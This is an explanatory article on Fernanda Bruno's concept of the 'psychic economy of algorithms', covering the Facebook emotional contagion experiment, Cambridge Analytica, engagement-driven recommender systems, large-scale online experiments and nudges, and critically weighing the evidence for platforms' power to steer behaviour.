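# Fernanda Bruno on the psychic economy of algorithms and the modulation of behaviour by platforms

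## Before 2019: Bruno's surveillance research and three Facebook cases

The psychic economy of algorithms (in Portuguese, *economia psíquica dos algoritmos*) is a concept from the study of digital surveillance. The Brazilian communication scholar Fernanda Bruno introduced it in 2018 to name the growing investment in algorithms that capture, analyse and use information about people's psychology and emotions. Social networks, apps and streaming services gather this information from what their users do online. Bruno argues that platform companies earn money from it, produce knowledge with it and use it to steer behaviour, which has turned their platforms into laboratories whose subjects mostly do not know they are taking part. She developed the argument with Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay, then doctoral students at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ). Their article *Economia psíquica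 dos algoritmos e laboratório de plataforma* (2019), published in the journal *Revista Famecos*, starts from three controversies over Facebook's data. Bruno had been studying surveillance for well over a decade by then.

### From digital traces to emotions

According to *Fernanda Glória Bruno*, her profile in the Brazilian researcher database BrCris, Bruno teaches in UFRJ's graduate programme in communication and culture and in its Institute of Psychology. She also coordinates the research group MediaLab.UFRJ and helped to found LAVITS, a Latin American network of scholars who study surveillance, technology and society. Her post in psychology is relevant because her later argument concerns psychological models as much as data.

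Bruno (2022), in *Racionalidade algorítmica & subjetividade maquínica*, dates this line of research to 2003. She writes that she has since been trying to understand how the new scale and nature of the data companies extract from online activity change the production of knowledge about individuals and populations, and how those who hold that knowledge use it to intervene in conduct. Much of this work concerned digital traces, the records left by clicks, searches and purchases. Her book *Máquinas de ver, modos de ser* ("Machines for seeing, ways of being") came out in 2013. Eduardo de Jesus, who interviewed her that year for *Vigilância hoje*, introduced her as one of the main thinkers on contemporary surveillance. Bruno cites the book for the point, repeated in her later work, that automated monitoring is largely predictive. Its operators look for patterns in large volumes of data to forecast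 what people will do and act on it beforehand.

In 2018 Bruno and four colleagues edited *Tecnopolíticas da vigilância* ("Technopolitics of surveillance"), a collection that starts from Latin American experience. Saliba's (2021) review of the book, *A vigilância como objeto de pesquisa*, summarises Bruno's own chapter on Rio de Janeiro. The city runs an operations centre where algorithms filter urban data, such as data on traffic and flooding, and officials can intervene before a problem occurs. Bruno saw a political risk in the performative use of these forecasts, which can help to produce the reality they are presented as only describing. She contrasted this with Vila Autódromo, a community threatened with removal because of construction for the Olympic Games, where a drone survey gave residents their own aerial photographs. The book also includes an interview by Bruno, Bentes and Faltay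 with an architect who works on visual evidence.

The collection opens with a Portuguese translation of "Big Other", an essay by Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School. *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) describes a new form of capitalism in which companies extract data about people's behaviour, turn it into a commodity and create markets for predicting and modifying what people do. Zuboff calls this surveillance capitalism, and the power that comes with it "Big Other". Google is her main example, and she writes that it is to surveillance capitalism what General Motors was to managerial capitalism. Industrial capitalists brought labour and land into the market, and Zuboff (2019) later wrote in *New Labor Forum* that surveillance capitalists lay claim to private experience. *A Era do Capitalismo de Vigilância*, the Portuguese edition of her book on the subject, opens with a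 definition in which human experience is free raw material for hidden commercial practices. Bruno and her co-authors often draw on this account, although they prefer the term "data capitalism".

Bruno's own term, the psychic economy of algorithms, appeared on 12 June 2018 in a short essay in the Brazilian newspaper *Nexo*, with a subtitle that translates as "when the laboratory is the world". Bruno and colleagues credit that essay when they define the term as the contemporary technoscientific, economic and social investment in algorithmic processes for capturing, analysing and using psychic and emotional information drawn from people's data and actions on digital platforms. They regard the interest in the emotional "tonality" of online actions as new. A company that once recorded only that someone shared a post now also wants to know whether that person was angry or delighted.

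The definition covers companies that only analyse moods as well as those that act on them, and it does not require the analysis to be accurate. Both features matter for the three cases because, in all of them, the evidence of data collection is much stronger than the evidence of influence.

### The emotional contagion experiment

Emotional contagion is the passing of an emotion from one person to another without the second person being aware of it. Psychologists had observed it in laboratories, where people meet face to face. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, asked whether it also happens through text on a screen. Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team, and the other two were at Cornell University. Their experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook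 in English. (Bruno and her co-authors date it to 2014, which is when the results came out.)

The researchers worked on the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook shows each user. Friends usually write more than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm already selects what appears. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. It found positive words in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. Some users then saw fewer positive posts, and others saw fewer negative posts. Each time a user viewed the feed, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and the researchers did not alter direct messages.

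Each of these two groups had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The experiment needed two controls because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so removing a tenth of the positive posts shortens the feed by 4.68%, while removing a tenth of the negative ones shortens it by only 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week, and the researchers counted the emotional words in those updates. The changes below are relative to the matching control group, and changes in the share of emotional words are in percentage points.

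| Posts cut from the feed | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 | up 0.04 | 96.7% as many |
| Negative | up 0.06 | down 0.07 | 99.7% as many |

The direction of the effect fits contagion. Kramer and his co-authors add that mimicry alone cannot explain it, because people who saw fewer negative posts also became slightly more positive. But the effect is tiny. The roughly 620,000 people who posted wrote about 122 million words, or around 200 each, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word over the week for every five people. The measure is also indirect, since it counts the words people chose to post, which may not reflect how they felt.

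Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that they add up at Facebook's scale. They estimate that in early 2013 even the weakest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Bruno and colleagues even suggest that the results are scientifically irrelevant, but they agree that small effects can have large consequences on a platform of this size.

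They are more interested in the last column of the table. They say that exposure to emotional content of either kind made users more active and engaged, and that the original paper mentions this only as a kind of side effect. This reverses the result, because the researchers only removed emotional posts from people's feeds, after which people wrote less. The paper calls this a withdrawal effect. The comparison with the control groups does suggest that people wrote less because the missing posts were emotional, and not just because the feed was shorter. It does not show whether a feed with more emotion than usual would have made people write more.

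The original paper, though, supports Bruno's reading of the company's motives better than her own article suggests, because engagement was part of the study's purpose from the start. Kramer and colleagues explain that Facebook continually tests its ranking algorithm to show people the content they will find most relevant and engaging. They present their study as one such test, of whether "posts with emotional content are more engaging".

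Publication caused a public outcry, mostly because nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish, based on the information the editors had been given. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's data collection may have fallen short of the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects.

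That last point is probably the most useful for Bruno. A university team that planned the same manipulation on its own would normally have had to justify it to an ethics board, while a company could run it as routine product testing. A group of journal editors observed in *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* that research on people through the internet was not new. The Facebook study seemed unique to them because of its size and the controversy around it.

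### The leaked Australian document

In May 2017, a leak suggested that Facebook employees were offering advertisers something more ambitious than the contagion experiment, which dealt with the words people post. Two executives at the company's Australian branch had prepared an internal report as a presentation for one of the country's main banks. Bruno and colleagues, drawing on reporting in *The Guardian*, write that the report showed the company monitored young people's posts, photos and videos in real time to determine when they supposedly felt anxious, nervous, silly, defeated or like failures. The database covered about 1.9 million secondary school students, 1.5 million university students and 3 million young workers.

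Facebook replied that the reporting was misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It also said that nobody had ever used the analysis to target advertisements, but admitted that the work had not gone through its usual research review.

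The document was a sales presentation, and the executives had reason to exaggerate because they wanted to impress a client. It does not prove that software can recognise that a 16-year-old feels defeated, or that the bank or anyone else ever timed an advertisement to a bad mood. But Facebook's denial was about targeting, and the company did not dispute that the analysis had taken place. By its own account, Facebook had captured and analysed emotional information on a large scale and discussed it with an advertiser. Bruno's definition requires little more than that. Her stronger claim, that such information serves to steer behaviour, needs other evidence.

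### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known of the three cases concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political marketing consultancy. In September 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, spoke at the Concordia Summit, a meeting of business and political leaders, about the firm's work for Senator Ted Cruz in that year's Republican primaries. Nix claimed that advertising based on psychological profiles worked better than the usual targeting by demographic group. The talk attracted little attention until March 2018, when *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee. Wylie revealed that the firm had used data from Facebook profiles, without the users' consent, to target political advertising in favour of Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election. Bruno and colleagues put the number of Facebook profiles at about 87 million, a later figure than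 the 50 million in *The Guardian*'s first headline.

The data came through a Facebook app called *thisisyourdigitallife*, a personality test based on the Big Five model. The model describes personality along five broad dimensions: extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Psychologists derived it by analysing the words people ordinarily use to describe themselves and each other, rather than from a particular theory of the mind. A Big Five questionnaire can have from 20 to 300 questions and gives a score on each dimension. It is among the most widely accepted and replicated personality tests.

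About 270,000 people took the test on the app. This also exposed the data of their Facebook friends, who had not taken the test and did not know about it, amounting to more than 300 profiles per test-taker. Bruno and colleagues therefore compare the test to a Trojan horse and consider its psychological content relatively secondary. The firm mainly wanted relational data, which show how people are connected and how their activity compares with that of others.

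The test scores were still useful, as an earlier app shows. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, researchers at the University of Cambridge, ran *myPersonality* on Facebook between 2007 and 2012. It offered users a Big Five test and asked for permission to use their scores and profile data in academic research. With both, researchers can look for correlations, such as between extraversion and number of friends, or between agreeableness and how often someone is tagged in photos by others. They can then use these correlations to estimate the personality of people who never took a test, based only on their activity. A 2012 paper from this project, which Bruno and colleagues quote, reported relatively accurate predictions, with extraversion the easiest trait to predict and agreeableness the hardest. According to Bruno and colleagues, Cambridge Analytica's app followed the same model, but without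 the consent of the 87 million users.

It is unclear whether this let the firm change anyone's vote, and official inquiries later described its methods much less dramatically than Nix had. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. The UK Information Commissioner, whose office had seized the firm's equipment, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that most of its techniques were well known and widely available. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably far less accurate for anyone else, and some of the firm's staff had been sceptical.

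These findings support the charge of improper data collection but weaken Wylie's description of the project as a psychological weapon. They weaken Bruno's argument less, because she and her co-authors had never accepted the firm's claims at face value. Bruno and colleagues wrote in 2019 that promises to predict personality and guide behaviour, whether from companies or scientific papers, were far from consistently reliable. They were still concerned, because even a wrong prediction determines what somebody sees, and a platform company can feed the error back into its algorithms and try again.

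## 2019: three uses of emotional data and the platform as a laboratory

Bruno and colleagues think the three Facebook cases show how platform companies ordinarily work, rather than being isolated abuses, and they spend most of their article trying to explain this. They argue that companies use psychological and emotional data in three ways at once: as the main "currency" of the platforms' business, as a source of knowledge about individuals and populations, and as a means of controlling behaviour, whether to sell a product or win a vote. They call these the economic, epistemological and behavioural management layers.

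Each layer depends on the other two. Suppose a man often watches videos about insomnia late at night. The company's software compares his activity with that of millions of other users and produces the knowledge that people like him tend to keep watching if something soothing comes next. The software then plays him a soothing video, which changes his behaviour by keeping him there for another twenty minutes. During those minutes he sees more advertisements, which earn the company money, and leaves more traces, which improve the next comparison.

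### How emotion became data

The economic layer begins with collecting data, and almost anything a user does is worth recording, including misspelt words, typing speed and messages written and then deleted. Bruno and colleagues follow Zuboff in arguing that companies sell both data for advertising and real-time access to people's online activity, so that clients can try to influence it.

Emotions are harder to collect than clicks because software can misread how people express them. "Great, another Monday" contains a positive word but is not a happy post. Facebook's buttons avoid this problem because users classify their emotions themselves. The Like button, launched in 2009, recorded only approval. In 2013 Facebook let people attach a feeling to their own status updates, with more than 200 faces for moods such as hopeful, frustrated, exhausted and nostalgic. In 2016 it added reaction icons,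 which offered six responses to other people's posts: Like, Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry. Each click on one of these icons records the user, the post, the post's author and an emotional label.

Bruno and colleagues stress the relational value of such records. One angry click is weak evidence about a person, but millions of them show which posts anger which groups of people, and who reacts to whom. The authors infer from the design of these features that their purpose is to supply algorithms with emotional data. That is plausible, although the icons also let people respond to a friend's bad news without "liking" it. The labels are also crude, since somebody who clicks Sad may be grieving or just being polite.

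### Correlations between parts of people

According to Bruno and colleagues, companies use these records to learn mostly about partial traits rather than individuals. Companies record and correlate these traits, such as someone's number of friends or score for extraversion, without regard to the whole person. Bruno and colleagues call them "dividual", a word they borrow from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze.

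The *myPersonality* research, on which Cambridge Analytica modelled its app, shows how this works. In *Personality and Patterns of Facebook Usage* (2012), Bachrach, Kosinski and colleagues used Big Five scores for about 180,000 Facebook users and counts of up to six things for each person: friends, groups, likes, uploaded photos, status updates and the times others had tagged them in photos. They calculated how strongly each count correlated with each trait, and used the counts to predict people's scores without needing to understand anyone as a whole.

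Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest, between extraversion and number of friends, was 0.177, so number of friends accounts for about 3% of the variation in extraversion. Bachrach and colleagues report that a model combining the counts explained more: 33% of the variation in extraversion and 26% in neuroticism, but only 1% in agreeableness, for 5,000 people with complete data. The link between agreeableness and photo tags, which Bruno and colleagues use as an example, is one of the weakest in the study.

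Even the better figures are open to some doubt. Bachrach and colleagues converted the scores to percentiles and measured the gap between predicted and actual scores with the root mean squared error (RMSE), a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The RMSE was between 27 and 29 percentile points, depending on the trait. If scores are spread evenly, as percentiles normally are, guessing the 50th percentile for everyone gives an RMSE of about 29. A model that explained a third of the variation in extraversion should have reduced it to about 24, but theirs reduced it only to 27.

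A prediction like this is nearly useless for judging one person, but it can still be worth money to an advertiser, who does not need to be right about anyone in particular. An advertisement shown to a million people with unusually many friends will reach a slightly more extraverted audience than one shown to a million random people. Bruno and colleagues therefore say that this knowledge works on two scales, because it comes from fragments of data about many people but companies use it to choose individual targets.

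### From prediction to capture

On the third layer, behavioural management, the authors write that for about a decade companies mostly followed a predictive model. These companies collected as much data as possible, looked for patterns, forecast what people would like or do, and acted on the forecast. The capture model, which now competes with the predictive one, aims to hold attention and produce engagement, and its measure of success is what users do in real time.

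Seaver (2018), in *Captivating algorithms*, calls this change the "captological turn". Seaver, an anthropologist, did fieldwork among US developers of music recommender systems between 2011 and 2016, but the best-known example of the change is Netflix. In 2009 the company paid $1 million to a team that had reduced the root mean square error (RMSE) of its star-rating predictions by 10%. Netflix never used the winning algorithm, which was complex and needed a lot of computing power. The company had also moved from DVD rental to streaming, and its priority was now to keep subscribers watching.

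A made-up example shows the difference. A recommender predicts how many stars Ana will give two programmes, and she then watches and rates both.

| Programme | Predicted stars | Ana's rating | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Baking contest | 3.5 | 3 | 135 |

Judged by star ratings, the recommender does fairly well. It is wrong by half a star each time, so its RMSE is 0.5, and it correctly puts the documentary first. But if the goal is viewing time, it should have put the baking contest first, because Ana watched that for nearly three times as long. To fix this, the engineers would have to give the system a different target, since more accurate star predictions would still put the documentary first. They would then no longer need Ana to rate anything.

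Developers also had technical reasons to give up on star ratings. People often rated the same item differently at different times, which limited the accuracy of predictions. Beyond a certain point, better predictions also did not make users more satisfied. Activity logs were far more plentiful than ratings, and developers began to treat skips, repeat plays and abandoned videos as "implicit" ratings, and time spent as a sign of enjoyment. Seaver argues that this eased a tension between engineers who wanted to help users and business people who wanted to capture them. The chief scientist of one music service said of new listeners, "I'm just trying to get you hooked."

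The psychology behind the capture model is older. BJ Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University in 1998 to develop "captology", a name derived from "computers as persuasive technologies". Popular works of behavioural economics, such as Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, gave designers a picture of users as impulsive in regular ways that a company can exploit. Nir Eyal, an alumnus of Fogg's lab, wrote *Hooked* (2014), a manual for building products that people use out of habit. He defines habits as things we do in response to cues with little or no conscious thought, such as opening Facebook as soon as we feel lonely. Habit matters to Bruno and colleagues because habitual users keep supplying data.

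But they go too far when they suggest that real-time intervention makes prediction unnecessary. To put the baking contest first, the recommender has to estimate how long Ana will watch it. Companies have changed what they predict, but Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that social media algorithms still choose content largely by its predicted views, clicks and watch time.

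### The platform laboratory and its errors

Capture also sustains what Bruno and colleagues call the platform laboratory, a place of continuous experiment in which users' activity feeds, tests and improves the algorithms, which then act on the users. Volunteers normally know when they have entered a psychologist's laboratory, but people take part in a platform's experiments just by going about their day. The company can observe them closely, while they can see very little of what it is doing.

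Bruno and colleagues have little faith in the science behind these practices. They point out that critics have attacked behavioural and psychometric research for about a century, and they suspect that the Big Five is popular mainly because machines can process it easily. But they don't think bad science makes the laboratory harmless, because methods that contain errors can still have effects.

They give three reasons. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, even a method that rarely works can affect many people. The company can test almost continuously and revise its methods after each failure. It also doesn't need to know who people are to influence them, because it can change what they see. Their example is the contagion experiment, which slightly changed what people wrote, although no one had inferred their personalities.

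The authors also call the laboratory performative. They cite the artist and researcher Ruben van de Ven, who argues that software for reading emotions from faces ends up giving people a guideline for expressing them. They also quote the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who was troubled less that behaviourism was wrong than that it might become true. If Facebook offers six reactions, people may get used to having six. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the authors offer little evidence for it.

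The point about errors has better support. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to persuade users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the company boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in this group instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

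Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake until the campaign supplied some, and the algorithm went on recommending similar videos afterwards. The evidence for the rise in use is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits what Bruno and colleagues say about errors, since a failed intervention made the system better at holding attention. The case is also awkward for Bruno and colleagues, because the company did change people's behaviour, but it had wanted them to watch less.

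### Do small effects add up?

The contagion experiment found only tiny effects, so the argument from scale needs better evidence. Researchers have since run other experiments on how platforms rank posts. Three of these had far fewer participants than Facebook's, but the researchers measured engagement, emotion or well-being, and political attitudes, and asked participants how they felt instead of counting emotional words.

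In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm. In 2023 they paid users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

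Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of the three studies, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' normal rankings with five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources. In the table, "s.d." stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ.

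| Experiment | Time and engagement | Emotion and well-being | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | No significant change | Anger and sadness moved by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in the feed, with no significant effect afterwards | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100 with less hostile content and fell by 2.5 with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Engagement up 0.14 s.d. with the algorithm switched on; no significant change with it switched off | No significant effect on well-being | Views on policy and news moved 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction with the algorithm on; no significant change with it off |
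| Stray and colleagues | Down 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit; up 0.32 on X | No effect on well-being; slightly worse reported experiences | The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100 |

These effects are small for each person but can matter in total. The extra 0.32 minutes a day on X is about 19 seconds, which no user would notice. Across 100 million users, it would come to more than 500,000 hours a day, which a company that sells advertising would notice. A slight shift in opinion could also matter in a close election. But the effect on each person is still small, and someone who stays 19 seconds longer has not lost control of their behaviour.

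The evidence on whether effects build up over time is mixed. Six months of altered feeds moved people's feelings about the parties by roughly as much as one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The interventions and measures differed, but the comparison gives no sign of accumulation. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. This effect seems to last, since people who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed. That could explain why switching it off changed so little, both on X and in an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the finding is close to Bruno's idea that platforms steer people by changing their surroundings.

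Experiments on individual feeds may also miss effects on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists might then write different posts. The team also could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

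The results on emotion fit less well with the account of Bruno and colleagues, who concluded from the contagion experiment that emotional content makes people more active. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder without significantly changing the time they spent on X. Also, none of the three teams used data about people's emotions to choose posts. They tested the effects of ranking in general, which is only part of what Bruno means by the psychic economy of algorithms.

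The claim that errors have effects also has a logical problem. If correct and wrong predictions both count as evidence of the laboratory's power, no result can count against it. The experiments could have contradicted the claim that ranking changes what people see and, to a small extent, what they do and think, but they mostly did not. The sleep campaign, which pushed people the wrong way, is not evidence for the separate claim that companies use emotional data to steer people towards ends the companies have chosen.

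A fair test of the second claim would have a platform company rank one group's feeds with data from emotional reactions and another group's without it, and let both systems learn for a year. If the first group did not stay longer, buy more or otherwise behave more as the company intended than the second, emotional data would add nothing to the company's power to steer users. Platform companies are well placed to run this test, but outside researchers would need their cooperation.

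## 2022: routine experiments on users and the comparison with Zuboff

Platform companies could easily run such a test, because they already experiment on their users every day. These routine experiments are an important part of *Racionalidade algorítmica & subjetividade maquínica* ("Algorithmic rationality and machinic subjectivity"), a 2022 chapter that extends Bruno's argument. The 2019 article was mostly about what companies do with emotional data. The chapter also covers how companies view the people who supply the data, and whether "manipulation" is a good word for what happens to them.

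### Algorithmic rationality

Bruno uses the term "algorithmic rationality" for ways of producing knowledge and managing conduct that rely on algorithms finding patterns in large volumes of data. Credit scoring is a simple example. A bank's software compares an applicant with millions of past borrowers and estimates the chance that she will default, which is a kind of knowledge. The bank then uses the estimate to decide whether to charge her more or refuse the loan, which changes what she can do.

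Bruno takes the link between knowledge and conduct from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. For Foucault, governing includes any attempt to shape how people act, so teachers and doctors govern, as ministers do. In the essay that Bruno cites, he describes governing as structuring the possible field of action of others, and she uses nearly the same phrase to describe what happens to users on platforms.

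Bruno draws on the British sociologist Nikolas Rose's history of psychology, in which laboratories and tests helped make people in industrial societies measurable and so easier to manage. She therefore sees platform laboratories as not entirely new. The closest model for her term is "algorithmic governmentality", the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's name for government through statistical correlation. Those who govern this way do not need to persuade people or even know their reasons, just as a bank assessing a loan applicant does not need to know why similar borrowers stopped paying.

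Bruno also stresses that companies have to manufacture their data. The Portuguese word *dados* means both "data" and "given", and she jokes that data are never given. Facebook's reaction icons, for example, turn a reader's mixed feelings into a click on Sad. Companies concentrate on behaviour because it is easier to turn into data than thoughts or dreams. Bruno's newer example is voice control, which gives a company the sound of the speaker's voice as well as the command. She writes that software can use the sound to detect age, anxiety or a blocked nose, but does not discuss how accurate this is.

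### Ten thousand experiments a year

Bruno's evidence that experiments are routine comes from Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist. According to the figures she takes from a 2014 article of his, Google ran about 10,000 experiments a year on search and advertising, with about 1,000 under way at any time. Anyone who used Google took part in dozens of them. (Her reference list gives Varian's *Big Data* (2014), a survey of statistical methods. A likelier source is Varian's *Beyond Big Data* (2014), a talk that covers continuous experiments.)

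In most online experiments, the company simply assigns users at random to different versions of a page and compares what they do. One person can be in many experiments at once because engineers can test parts of the page separately, such as the order of the search results and the colour of the advertisements.

Most of these tests lead to no change in the product. Varian reported in *Computer Mediated Transactions* (2010) that Google ran 6,000 experiments on web search in 2008 and made 450 to 500 changes as a result, about one for every thirteen experiments. The advertising team ran a similar number of experiments. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (2013) lists Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and several other companies that also used such experiments to develop their products. Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog in 2013 that its search engine had more than 250 experiments running on a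 typical day, and that almost every user was in at least one. These counts are more than a decade old, so today's totals may be very different.

Varian defends the practice by arguing that it makes sense to trust a manager's judgement when experiments are expensive, but that cheap experiments will probably give more reliable answers than even well-paid people can. He borrows a slogan from Ron Kohavi and colleagues, who warned companies against relying on the "Highest Paid Person's Opinion", or HiPPO. Bruno attributes the phrase to Varian and calls his argument cynical. That seems a little unfair, since Varian's example is a group of managers debating background colours, and an experiment is surely the better guide on that question.

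There is also a statistical reason to experiment, which Varian explains in *Big Data* with an identity from econometrics:

observed difference in outcome = average treatment effect on the treated + selection bias

Suppose people who leave a video service's autoplay on watch for 90 minutes an evening, and people who switch it off watch for 60. Keen viewers may be more likely to leave autoplay on, and perhaps they would have watched 20 minutes more than the others anyway. In that case, 20 minutes of the 30-minute difference is selection bias, and autoplay adds only 10. If the company instead decides at random who gets autoplay, the two groups will be alike on average, so the bias disappears and the company can measure the 10 minutes directly.

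Bruno's objections are about power, and she says little against the statistics. She argues that a very small group of companies holds an unprecedented amount of data and knowledge, and that most of their experiments follow no common protocol or regulation. She also repeats the point from 2019 that companies can observe their users far better than users can observe the experiments.

These objections are much stronger for an experiment that hides friends' cheerful posts to see whether people become gloomier than for one that changes the spacing between advertisements. Requiring informed consent for changes in spacing would be absurd, because every search would then begin with dozens of forms. Varian's totals combine all kinds of experiment, so they don't show how many involve users' emotions. Outsiders have no good way to find out, which supports Bruno's complaint about visibility.

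Bruno is less convincing when she contrasts platform experiments with science that tests hypotheses under controlled conditions. A randomised online experiment is controlled, and often better controlled than a psychologist's experiment with forty students. Her more interesting claim, which develops the 2019 idea of a performative laboratory, is that companies help make the world on which they test their models. She calls this "the fabrication of worlds" and thinks the problem goes beyond bad science or lost privacy.

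### The hijacking of the future

Bruno describes the future as an open reserve of possibilities, encounters and surprises. She argues that companies close off part of it when they anticipate what people will do next and make the actions the companies want more likely. She calls this the hijacking of the future (*sequestro do futuro*).

The danger is easiest to see in predictive policing. If software marks a man as likely to commit a crime, the police may act against him before he has done anything. He has little room to defend himself, since nobody can produce an alibi for a crime that has not happened. Bruno sees a fantasy of control in this. She recalls the writer William Burroughs's description of the paranoid as someone who wants to possess all the facts, including those that have not happened yet.

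Each prediction on social media has far lower stakes, but there are many more of them. Bruno mentions Facebook's claim that its AI platform could make six million predictions a second. Spread over a billion daily users, that is about 500 per person per day, and most of them are probably estimates of whether somebody will click on a particular post. The total is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and the use of these predictions to rank posts for engagement matters more.

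"Hijacking" is still a strong word for this. Newspaper editors also guess what readers will want and arrange the front page accordingly, and a Facebook user can ignore a post or close the app. But a platform company arranges a separate page for every reader, many times a day, and learns at once whether it worked. The experiments on feeds described earlier suggest that changing the ranking has a small effect on average.

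Some of Bruno's examples involve nudges rather than ranking. Nudges are small features of a situation that make one choice more likely without forbidding the others. Governments first used them to get people to save energy or pay their taxes on time, and companies now use them for marketing and engagement. Bruno's best-known example is Netflix, which loads the next episode of a series automatically. People are more inclined to let something continue than to start something new, so many keep watching. Uber similarly activates drivers' next ride before they have finished the current one, which Bruno argues makes them less likely to take breaks.

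She gives no measurements for either case. A queued ride also saves a driver from waiting unpaid, so some drivers might want the feature even if they knew its purpose. But a driver who is nudged into skipping a break works longer and may be tired behind the wheel, whereas a nudged Netflix viewer may lose an hour's sleep.

Neither feature needs psychological information about the individual. Netflix can turn on autoplay for everyone without knowing whether a particular viewer is anxious or extraverted. Both features are therefore good examples of modulation, but they do little to support Bruno's claim about the value of emotional data.

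### Irrational but responsible users

Nudges are based on the idea that users are "predictably irrational", which designers took from behavioural economics. This idea often comes with the claim that people cannot reliably say what they feel or want, while algorithms can find patterns in their behaviour that they are unaware of. Bruno argues that this view of users helps to justify behavioural design, because if people choose badly and do not know themselves, it seems reasonable for someone else to arrange their choices. She describes algorithmic rationality as feeding on the limits of human rationality and extracting value from them.

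But digital companies also address the same people as autonomous individuals, responsible for the results of their choices. Uber drivers are supposed to be entrepreneurs who manage their own time, and app users are supposed to improve themselves and compete. Bruno calls this a paradoxical interpellation. Interpellation means addressing people as a certain kind of person and so encouraging them to become one. She connects the paradox with neoliberalism, which in her account promotes individual autonomy while weakening the protection and solidarity that people depend on.

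The two pictures do not strictly contradict each other, since most people are sometimes irrational and courts still hold them responsible for what they do. The problem is that a company can treat its users as impulsive when it designs an app and as careful readers of contracts when somebody complains. This happened to some extent with the emotional contagion experiment, where Facebook's data policy served as proof of informed consent, although hardly anyone who accepted it could have expected such an experiment.

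Bruno says it is necessary to denounce manipulation by platform companies, and she wants regulators to deal with deliberate cases of it. She does not think this is enough, because critics often assume either that each of us has an inner self that could choose without any influence, or that good rules and enough transparency would make relations of power disappear. She believes neither. Following the French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, she holds that people are formed all the time by their relations with other people and with machines, so she asks which networks of influence we want to build.

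This is a fair criticism of some complaints about manipulation, but not all. Someone can object to autoplay because the company hid its purpose, or because autoplay works best on tired people, without believing that anyone ever makes a choice free of influence.

Bruno's question leads to different remedies. The usual answer to autoplay is a clear notice and an off switch, which leaves each viewer to resist alone. Bruno asks instead for collective care of the "sociotechnical ecosystem". Her chapter does not apply this idea to particular features, but it could mean that viewers or a regulator decide that episodes should stop by default after the second one, or that Uber drivers get a say in how the app assigns rides. She also cites an article by Rafael Grohmann about platforms that delivery workers own.

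Bruno wants regulation of monopolies and abuses, and more imagination about technology outside the large companies. At the 2021 *Seminário Internacional de Governança da Internet*, held by Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br), she had pointed to precedents including the free software movement, community-run networks and the process that produced the Marco Civil, Brazil's basic law on internet rights.

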